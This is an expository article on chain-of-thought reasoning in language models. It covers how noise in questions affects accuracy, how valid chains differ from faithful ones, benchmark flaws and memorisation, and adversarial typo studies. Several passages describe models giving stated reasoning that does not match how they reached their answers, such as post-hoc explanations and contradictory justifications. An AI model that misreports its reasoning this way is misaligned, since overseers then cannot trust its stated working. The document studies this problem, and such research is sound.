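# Chain-of-thought reasoning under noisy inputs, and whether faithfulness scores detect flawed reasoning

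## Chains of thought, noise, and the difference between a valid and a faithful chain

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes while answering a question. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes each token from all the text before it. Given a sum or a puzzle, it can answer immediately or write out some working first. Writing out the working often raises the share of correct answers. Many readers also take the working for an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether they should depends on how reliable the working is when the question is noisy, and on how closely it matches the computation that produced the answer.

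### From worked examples to reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its name and standard form. Its prompts put eight solved problems, each with the working written out, before the question, and the model then wrote out its own working. In one example, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The question after it is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the example gave only its answer. When the example included the working, the model wrote 23 - 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. Small models gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains.

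Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps themselves mattered. In one variant the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and in another it wrote the steps after the answer. Both variants did about as well as answering without any steps, so for those models the steps written before the answer seem to have helped produce it.

Chain-of-thought prompting does not require worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, collected the text that followed, and then prompted the model again for its final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% with eight worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the same phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The benefit varies by task in other models too. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague,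 Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

Today's reasoning models write chains because their developers trained them to. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the working between the required tags. Training then made an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. No part of the reward depended on whether the steps were correct. The chains nevertheless grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and came to include checks, fresh starts and a sudden increase in the word "wait", while accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to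 77.9%. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages of training, including a reward for keeping the chain in one language.

These chains differ from the older ones in length, in how users obtain them and in who can read them. The chains in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) averaged four sentences. OpenAI tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. Asking for a chain now achieves little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), adding "Think step by step" to 198 PhD-level science questions changed the average scores of three reasoning models by about 3%, up for two and down for the third. Worked examples can even hurt performance, and Guo and colleagues advise users of DeepSeek-R1 to leave them out.

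OpenAI's interface now withholds the raw chain. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, users of its Claude models get at most a summary written by a different model, and they cannot switch the reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2. Outside researchers who want to read or edit a full chain therefore have to use openly released models, and much of the evidence on noise and faithfulness comes from models smaller or older than the ones most people use.

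### An apple problem and its dependency graph

Sara picks 12 apples on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. Five of them are small. How many apples does she pick in all?

The answer is 20, and a dependency graph shows why. This is a diagram of which quantities in a problem are needed to compute which others. Here it has one point each for Monday's 12 apples, Tuesday's 8, the total and the five small apples. Arrows run to the total from Monday's and Tuesday's apples, but not from the five small apples. The number of small apples is therefore a distractor, a fact that is part of the story but isn't needed to find the answer. If the question were "How many of the apples are not small?", the answer would be 15. The graph would gain a point for that answer, with arrows from the total and from the five small apples, so the number of small apples would no longer be a distractor.

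Here are four chains a model might write for the original question.

| Steps written | Final answer | Valid chain? | Faithful chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 8 = 20 | 20, correct | Yes | Yes, if this addition produced the answer |
| 12 + 8 = 20, then 20 - 5 = 15 | 15, wrong | No | Yes, if the subtraction produced the answer |
| 12 + 8 = 25, then 25 - 5 = 20 | 20, correct | No | Yes, if the two slips produced the answer |
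| 12 + 8 = 20 | 20, correct | Yes | No: the model already had 20 from elsewhere |

The chain that ends at 15 has correct arithmetic but mistakenly uses a quantity that does not affect the total. In the chain that starts with 25, the model adds wrongly and then subtracts the small apples, and the two errors cancel. The top and bottom rows contain the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading. This is the central difficulty in measuring faithfulness.

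### Noise and where it enters

Noise is any change to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged but makes the input harder to use. Adding the sentence about small apples is noise, because Sara's total is 20 with or without it. Misspelling words, as in "Sara piks 12 aples on Munday", is also noise. Raising Tuesday's count from 8 to 9 is not, because it changes the answer to 21.

Noise can enter through the question, as in both of those cases, or through the worked examples, for instance if the solution about Roger's tennis balls reads 5 + 6 = 12. It can also enter through the chain while the model is writing it. The model computes each token from everything before it, so earlier steps are input to later ones. For example, an experimenter can stop the model after its first line, replace that line with 12 + 8 = 25, and let the model continue.

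Lanham and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. In one, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have four or more. They changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model then computed 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

When a model reaches the right answer despite an error planted in its chain of thought, a test of robustness to noise gives it credit. A test of faithfulness may count the same behaviour against it, because an answer that ignores the written steps did not come from them. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that the correct answer is perhaps preferable in this case but would still be unfaithful. The conflict eases if the model corrects the chain openly. Suppose the planted error is 12 + 8 = 25. A model that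 writes "wait, 12 + 8 is 20" and then answers 20 has recovered from the noise and left a chain that leads to its answer, whereas a model that answers 20 without correcting the 25 has recovered silently.

### Accuracy, validity and faithfulness

Answer accuracy is the share of questions whose final answer is correct, whatever the chain contains. A chain is valid if its steps are correct and lead from the question to the stated answer. Cox and colleagues sort chains by whether a premise is false (12 + 8 = 25) and whether the conclusion fails to follow from true premises (five apples are small, so the total is 15). A chain is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

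A chain can contain invalid steps and still reach the correct answer, for example when two errors cancel. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to correct GSM8K answers and found that two had reached the right number by coincidence. They also read 50 chains that led to wrong answers, and 46% of these were almost right, with only a calculator error or one missing step. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how flawed the reasoning was.

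The reverse case, a valid chain marked wrong, is rarer. A valid chain ends in a correct answer by definition, so the error must be in the marking. Either the answer key is wrong or the grading program reads the wrong part of the reply. Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the model's final reply as its answer. Under that rule, "12 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, so 20 in all" is graded as an answer of 12.

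Faithfulness is independent of both. If the model really did subtract the small apples, the chain ending in 15 is an accurate record of a mistake, and a reader can use it to see what went wrong. A chain can also be valid even though the model computed its answer another way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It reports that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is correct but is not the method it had used. The model gave this description after its answer, so it is not quite a chain of thought, but it shows the same mismatch between the stated reasoning and the actual computation.

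How often do these properties come apart? In Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, two expert annotators judged the faithfulness of more than 1,000 chains from four models. They counted 605 chains that were faithful with a correct answer, 185 unfaithful with a correct answer, 189 faithful with a wrong answer and 204 unfaithful with a wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of the correct answers therefore came with a chain the annotators called unfaithful, and almost half of the wrong ones came with a faithful chain. The annotators' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97. (Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance level and 1 for complete agreement.)

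Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they saw only the text and could agree about it while both being wrong about the computation behind it. Their guidelines also counted a chain as unfaithful if it had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, and these flaws account for about 58% of the unfaithful labels. Many of those chains are invalid in the sense used here, but they don't necessarily misreport the model's process.

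Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in behaviour by putting 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to each of 15 models. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of an Argentine salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no. Asked the reverse, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense across continents and again answered no. Contradictory pairs like this one made up 13% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The low figures are encouraging, but unfaithfulness could be more common than they suggest, since Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not enough to prove it.

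A third approach, described in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), is to generate chains whose origin is known. For genuine chains, the model solves the problem step by step. For post-hoc chains, which are written after the answer is settled, the model receives the correct answer and a request for convincing reasoning towards it. A model that is told Sara has 20 apples and asked for the working will very likely write 12 + 8 = 20.

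Even then, a post-hoc chain is not necessarily unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues note. Suppose the model adds 12 and 8 internally before it writes anything, and then writes 12 + 8 = 20. The written step played no part in producing the answer, but it correctly describes the computation that did. The chain in the bottom row of the table is unfaithful because the 20 came from somewhere else, such as a hint in the prompt or a copy of the problem in the training data. Tests that delete or alter steps measure whether the answer depends on the written chain, not whether the chain accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

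### Counting how well a score separates chains

A faithfulness score is an automatically computed number meant to show how faithful a chain is. Researchers usually grade the score itself by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random flawed chain as more suspect than a random sound one. "Flawed" may mean invalid, unfaithful or both, depending on the study.

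Suppose a score gives three flawed chains suspicion values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound chains 0.5 and 0.2. The flawed chain has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs of one flawed and one sound chain, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank sound chains as more suspect.

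AUROC measures only how well a score ranks chains, so a score with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when flawed chains are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chains are flawed, and a cutoff catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the sound chains. That gives 9 correct detections and 99 false alarms.

The same count works for any two groups, and Cox and colleagues used it to test whether a model's answer is already settled before the chain begins. They recorded the internal activations of five small models at the last token before the chain and used them to predict whether the model would answer yes or no. On spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the prediction had an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Logical deduction was also the task on which writing a chain raised accuracy most, in one model from 65.4% to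 89.6%, so models seem to form their answer during the chain when they need the chain to solve the task. Lanham and colleagues found a looser connection between how much the chain improves accuracy and how much the answer depends on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain added only about one percentage point of accuracy, yet cutting it short changed the model's answer more than on six of the seven other tasks.

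## What GSM8K, MATH and CommonsenseQA can and cannot test

Most researchers who study noise or faithfulness take their questions from public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. They then misspell or pad the questions, or edit the reasoning chains that models write in reply. Much of the math comes from GSM8K and MATH, and CommonsenseQA supplies questions about everyday life. The choice of benchmark matters because some questions have chains that nobody can check step by step, and others have answers that the models may already know.

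### Three benchmarks and their chains

OpenAI released GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, in 2021. It has 7,473 word problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them, each with a written solution. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, solutions take two to eight steps, nearly all of them basic arithmetic. Each answer is a single number. In a typical problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? The solution is 16 - 3 - 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18.

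Chains for such problems are fairly easy to check. A program can redo each sum, but someone still has to compare the sums with the story. A chain that reads 16 - 3 = 13, then 13 × 2 = 26 has correct arithmetic but omits the four eggs used for muffins. Matching the chain against the written solution doesn't work either, since a model may reasonably add the three and the four before subtracting. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) give this variety of valid routes as a reason for grading outcomes instead of the structure of the solution.

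MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also released in 2021, has 12,500 problems with written solutions. According to *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the problems come from American high-school competitions, cover seven subjects and range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. In one problem, ten people sit around a table, three of them are picked at random, and the solver must find the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and in 10 of them the three are sitting together, so the answer is 1/12. Because an answer can be a fraction, a root or a whole expression, the grading program has to recognise that 10/120 equals 1/12.

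Checking a MATH chain takes some mathematical knowledge, but a checker can still find the exact line where it fails. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard that uses 500 of the problems, shows one model's attempt at 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrote this as 3 plus three squared cotangents and calculated those as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then added them to get about 8 instead of 9, so it answered 11 instead of 12.

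Unlike GSM8K and MATH, CommonsenseQA is a test of everyday knowledge, with five options per question. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI published it in 2019. Crowdworkers wrote its 12,247 questions around related concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. One question is where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the options are a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The answer marked correct is populated areas.

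CommonsenseQA has no written solutions, so a study can measure whether noise changes the chosen option but has to rely on human or model judgement to assess the steps. For example, one question asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. Wei and colleagues used it as a worked example, with a chain saying that only populated areas have a lot of people, which is false of a race track on race day. Another chain could admit that race tracks draw crowds and argue that "populated areas" fits the wording better, and a third could go through the options one at a time. The dataset provides no way to settle which chain is right. Its fixed options make it easy to measure how much the probability of an answer changes when someone edits the chain, but a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, whereas a blind guess at a numerical answer in GSM8K is almost never right.

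People agreed with CommonsenseQA's answer key only about 89% of the time when the benchmark's creators tested them. Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness, but some must come from questions with more than one defensible option. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026) audited three social reasoning benchmarks in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* and found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. They did not audit CommonsenseQA, but one of the three, SocialIQa, has a similar multiple-choice format.

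### Saturation and faulty labels

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. MATH became saturated about four years after its release. The best score was around 6% at release, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 96.4% on the 500 problems Vals AI used, just ahead of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Vals AI no longer runs new models on MATH. In April 2026, CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed GSM8K scores of 99.7% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 99.2% for GPT-5.

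A saturated benchmark can still show serious damage from noise, since a score of 99% has plenty of room to fall, but mild damage is harder to detect. Suppose a model gets 13 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions wrong, and six of those are due to a faulty question or answer key, leaving seven real mistakes. If typing errors double the real mistakes, accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.5%. The standard error of a score this high is about 0.3 points, so the drop could be mistaken for chance. On easy questions, noise can also add a useless step to the chain, or a mistake that the model later corrects, without changing the answer.

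Some of the remaining errors come from faults in the benchmark itself. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave samples from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. These 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction puts the share of GSM8K with errors at 5%. One removed question begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". The count is a lower bound, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

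Before the cleaning, the models made an average of 10.1 errors on these questions. Afterwards they made 5.2, so about 48% of the apparent errors came from the benchmark and the rest from the models. DeepSeek-R1 still made one error on the 274 cleaned questions, and Mistral Small made 19. Vendrow and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classrooms of 66 students, it correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then explained that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

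The audit makes the very highest scores look odd. A model that scores 99.7% on GSM8K gives an answer that differs from the key on about four questions. If faults are as common in the whole test set as in the sample, between 66 and 119 questions are faulty, and the model must be giving the expected answer to nearly all of them. Perhaps most of the faults are ambiguities that a good model resolves as the question's writer did, but a model that had learned the answer key would get the same score.

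### Memorised questions

GSM8K and MATH have been online since 2021, so models may have been trained on their problems. To find out how much this inflates scores, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared GSM8K with GSM1k, a new set of problems matched to it on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve them. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. Many of the leading models showed hardly any drop.

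Huang and colleagues found a starker case when they slightly altered MATH problems in ways that left the original method of solution intact. MetaMath-13B, an older model tuned for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training portion but only 7.3% of the altered versions. On problems from the test portion, which it was not supposed to have seen, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the altered versions. Training on the training portion is legitimate, but very little of what the model had learned carried over to the altered problems. For o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, all four figures were above 93%.

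Newer models also sometimes seem to recall answers. While checking rewritten questions, Singh and colleagues found faulty rewrites to which models still gave the original answer. One original problem mixes a peach drink that is four-sixths water with a grape drink that is two-fifths water, spills some of the peach drink and asks how much water is left. The answer is 14 litres. A rewrite mistakenly made the peach drink 60% water, which lowers the correct answer to 13.4 litres. Singh and colleagues present Llama 4 Maverick's reply as a case where the original answer appears without explanation. The reply also gives the grape drink's share of water as 2/5, as in the original, while the rewrite has 40%. The two are equal, so this could be a coincidence.

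Memorisation is an especially serious problem for noise tests because noise, by definition, does not change the correct answer. A model that remembers the answer to GSM8K's question about Janet's ducks, 18, can give it however badly the question is misspelled, and will be scored as robust. Its chain of thought may be valid, but it won't be faithful. Changing the numbers in the question prevents this because 18 is then wrong.

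### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. A template for a question about Sara's apples would replace her name and the numbers with blanks, give each blank a range of permitted values, and add conditions where needed to keep the answer a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions that require the same reasoning steps as the originals.

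Of the 25 models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than would be expected from their scores on the generated sets. Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the new sets, while GPT-4o scored 95% and 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also drew a much broader conclusion, that language models imitate reasoning steps they have seen and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

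A sample of 100 questions is small for that conclusion. A model with an 83% chance of solving any one question will quite often score 79% or 87% on a particular hundred, since the standard error is nearly 4 points. The significance test in Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), objected that the originals are also a sample, so the test should allow for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject that assumption but concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant if it is accepted. The count of 21 out of 25 doesn't solve the problem, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If these were slightly easier than their rewrites, nearly every model would have done worse on the rewrites.

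The original questions do seem to have been slightly easier. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) measured the size of a question's numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. Janet's question contains the figures 16 and 2, so its total is log 16 + log 2, or about 1.5. Its "three" and "four" don't count because they are written as words. The generated questions had systematically larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close and argued that models can handle calculations of that size.

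Długosz and colleagues then reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Only eight models' performance changed significantly, none of them larger than about 9 billion parameters, and allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of those eight. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under each of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. The rerun makes a general failure of reasoning an unlikely explanation for the drops, but it doesn't show that the other twelve models were unaffected, because with only 100 templates a small real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

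Singh and colleagues reran the comparison on 14 newer models and settings, most of them from 2025. On average, accuracy was 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions. The drop was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.2 for o3 and 5.2 for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. Rewording the questions without changing any facts was enough to lower accuracy by 1.2 points. Some of the generated questions are also broken. In one, Faisal catches four cod, but the question gives only the weights of the first, the second and the last, presumably because the template varied the number of fish without adding a weight for the extra one.

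GSM-Symbolic is only partly suitable as a test of noise, because it changes both names and numbers, and only the new names count as noise. A model that fails a question with new numbers may have trouble with the calculation itself. Mirzadeh and colleagues also built GSM-NoOp, a version with distractors, which comes closer to noise in the strict sense.

### Eight changes to Janet's ducks: GSM-Plus

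In *GSM-PLUS*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) altered each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions in eight ways to make 10,552 new ones. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts and human annotators corrected nearly a fifth of them. The table shows how Janet's question, whose original answer is $18, changes.

| Change | Janet's question afterwards | Correct answer | Noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical substitution | 20 eggs; she eats five, bakes with six and charges $3 | $27 | No |
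| Digit expansion | 1,600 eggs, of which 400 go into muffins | $2,394 | No |
| Integer-decimal-fraction conversion | "Three" becomes 1/4 and $2 becomes $2.50 | Not $18 | No |
| Adding an operation | Two more eggs go into a hair mask | $14 | No |
| Reversing an operation | She makes $18; what does one egg cost? | $2 | No |
| Problem understanding | Same facts in different words | $18 | Yes |
| Distractor insertion | Two eggs go to a parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | $18 | Yes |
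| Critical thinking | The number of eggs laid is missing | None; the model should point this out | No |

Of the changes GSM-Plus makes to problems, only rewording and distractors leave the answer unchanged. The overall score therefore mostly reflects changes that are not noise, and only the results for those two types measure robustness to noise. The models Li and colleagues tested, from 2022 and 2023, did fairly well with rewording and new numbers, but much worse with distractors, added or reversed operations, and missing information.

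GPT-4, the best of them, scored 93.25% on GSM8K and 85.58% on GSM-Plus. Li and colleagues report this as a performance drop rate of 8.23%, the fall as a share of the original score (1 - 85.58/93.25). They also found that GPT-4 solved both the original question and its variation in 81.54% of pairs. It therefore solved only the original in 11.7% of pairs and only the variation in 4.0%. Outcomes changed in about twice as many pairs as the net fall of 7.7 points suggests, and any noise test that reports only average accuracy can understate changes in the same way. In the rerun by Singh and colleagues, the newer models lost an average of 5.4 points on GSM-Plus, excluding the missing-information questions.

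### Small edits that change the method: MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues had twelve doctoral students write a simple and a hard version of each of 279 level-5 MATH problems, keeping as much of the original text as possible. The simple version can still be solved by the original method, while a small edit in the hard version makes that method fail. The correct answer changes in both versions, so neither counts as noise.

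In the hard version of the problem about ten people at a table, three people give presentations in a specific order, and the question asks for the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to seat the three presenters. The second must sit between the other two, so there are ten possible seats for the second and two ways to place the others. That gives 20 arrangements and a probability of 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly concluded that the three must be sitting consecutively, but then gave 1/12, the answer to the original version. It solved the problem in half of 20 repeated trials.

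o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones, while GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Some of the drop on the hard version is expected, because the annotators deliberately chose edits that call for harder mathematics. To separate this effect from memorisation, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as applying a familiar technique without checking that it still fits. Those are rough estimates from a very small sample. Showing a model the original problem and its solution as a worked example could make such errors more common.

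MATH-Perturb can catch a failure that noise tests miss. A model could do well on every noise test by treating small changes in wording as unimportant, but it would then get the hard version of the seating problem wrong.

### A new story with the same numbers: GSM-SEM

GSM-SEM, built by Singh and colleagues, changes the story in each question but keeps the numbers and the answer. In one example, Susan bakes 100 cookies for six nephews and her husband takes four. In the new version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for six cousins and finds four spoiled. The answer is 16 each in both versions. Language models generate the new stories, either from the original question or by working backwards from its solution. A program then checks the numbers, another model checks the quality, and human reviewers review everything that remains. Because the answer stays the same, anyone can generate new questions without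 writing a new answer key.

Rewriting a question without changing its answer fits the definition of noise, although some rewrites also add a calculation. In one example, "all but $11" of $1,100 becomes "1% of her money as change", so the model has to work out the $11. Because the answer stays the same, a model that has memorised it can still get the question right.

The headline result is an average drop of 4.0 points across the 14 models and settings, with all 14 drops statistically significant, but this figure depends on a filter. Three other models first attempt every rewrite, and a rewrite that all three solve is kept only if its wording is moderately similar to the original's. This removes many of the easy rewrites, so the remaining set will look harder even if the new stories add no difficulty. Without the filter, the average drop is 2.3 points and 11 of the 14 drops are significant.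 If the filter instead removes every rewrite that all three models solved, the average drop is 12.0 points. The unfiltered 2.3 points is the fairest estimate, and it is about twice the drop from simple rewording.

Singh and colleagues also rewrote GSM-Symbolic questions, whose numbers differ from those in GSM8K. With the same filter as in the headline result, accuracy was 8.3 points lower than on the original GSM8K questions, compared with 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic without the rewriting. The filter inflates the 8.3-point drop too, but changing the numbers before adding noise is a good approach for noise tests in general, because it makes a memorised answer useless and the noise can then be added without changing the new answer.

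## Typing errors, stray punctuation and scrambled text in the question

Surface noise changes how a question is written but not its facts. Researchers usually add it with a short program that picks a place in the question, applies a change from a fixed list, and repeats. They set the amount of noise as a number of changes or a share of the question's words. A change counts as noise only if a person could still find the right answer, and most researchers check this with automatic measures instead of asking people.

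Most of these studies grade only the final answer, so they miss any input change that spoils the chain of thought but leaves the answer right. *Misaligning Reasoning with Answers* (2025) examines this kind of mismatch.

### Typing errors on important words

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, introduced four common typing errors: hitting a neighbouring key ("thr" for "the"), doubling a letter, leaving one out, and adding an extra space. They edited only the question and any answer options, leaving the worked examples and "Let's think step by step" unchanged.

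They chose errors that make the model more likely to give one fixed reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question," rather than placing errors at random. The method needs access to the model's internal weights. It first computes how strongly each word of the question affects the probability of that reply. It then produces a batch of candidate questions, each with one random error in one of the most influential words, and keeps the candidate that makes the reply most likely. Repeating this gives questions with 1, 2, 4 or 8 errors.

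One GSM8K question asks for the price in cents of each stick of jerky when an $18 bag of 30 is discounted by $3. The answer is 50. After eight edits, "beef" had become "beec", "each" had become "eacn" and "jerky" had become "jer kg". Most people could still solve it, although "kg" could be mistaken for kilograms in a question about prices.

A single error of this kind lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. Randomly placed errors, which are more like everyday typing mistakes, had a very different effect.

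| Model | GSM8K accuracy, no errors | Errors in random places | Four chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

Random errors lowered Mistral-7B's score by 4.5 points and made no clear difference to the other two models, whose scores have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Errors chosen to do the most harm lowered scores by 10 to 17 points. Gan and colleagues present their work as a test of the mistakes that users naturally make, but the random errors are a better guide to those, because users don't search for the most harmful typo. The chosen errors show how far scores can fall when someone is trying to cause a failure.

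The search needs access to a model's weights, which are private for closed models, so Gan and colleagues tested those models on questions with typing errors chosen to mislead Mistral-7B. On samples of 100 GSM8K questions, eight errors lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. GPT-4's small loss is good evidence that most of the questions remained solvable, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 would resist errors chosen to mislead it, since these were chosen for Mistral-7B.

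Gan and colleagues also argue that people would hardly notice the errors, because the Jaccard coefficient between the original and edited questions stayed above 0.8. This coefficient is the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the items are words and four of a question's 40 distinct words are misspelled, the two versions share 36 words out of 44, which gives 0.82. The coefficient reflects only how many words changed, so "jer kg" lowers it no more than a harmless typo would. A mistyped number could change the correct answer, but numerals made up only 1.3% of the edited words, while nouns made up nearly half.

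The most common edit was an extra space, which a reader would barely notice. Gan and colleagues suggest that runs of spaces are rare in training data. In one plainly invalid chain they show, "year" had become "yar" and "has" had become "haas" in the question. The model called Regina "A" in its first step, then reversed the relation between the novels she wrote this year and last year. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the other correct answers were lost to similar misreadings, and how many to arithmetic slips or to apologies like the one the search targeted.

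### Random punctuation

In *ArithmAttack*, Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) inserted full stops, commas, colons, semicolons, question marks and exclamation marks at random positions in each question without changing the words. The number of marks was 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words. They tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on 180 problems from MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic questions.

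At the lightest noise level, the models lost between 0 and about 5 points on GSM8K. At the heaviest, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.3% to 77.0%, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73.8% to 67.2%, and Gemma 2 2B fell from 49.7% to 35.6%. All eight models lost accuracy on both datasets at that level.

Ul Abedin and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K it averaged 12.5% across the three levels, which is about 10% of all the questions. Accuracy fell by only 3.3 points on average, so about 7% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right. Stray punctuation is unlikely to improve the model's arithmetic, so many of these gains probably come from ordinary instability on questions it can only sometimes solve. Some of the changes from right to wrong must have the same cause. Running the clean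 questions twice would show how often answers change without any added noise.

Which dataset looks more fragile depends on the measure. Ul Abedin and colleagues conclude that noise did more harm on GSM8K, where the success rate is higher for seven of the eight models. But at the heaviest noise level, seven of the eight lost more percentage points on MultiArith. Llama 3.1, for example, lost 15.6 points on MultiArith and 5.2 on GSM8K.

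The grading program adds uncertainty. In a hand check of 100 GSM8K replies from Mistral-7B, it failed to extract the answer from 9, a larger share than the model's entire 5.7-point drop at the heaviest noise level. If noisy questions make a model less likely to end its reply in the requested format, part of the drop comes from failed extraction rather than worse reasoning.

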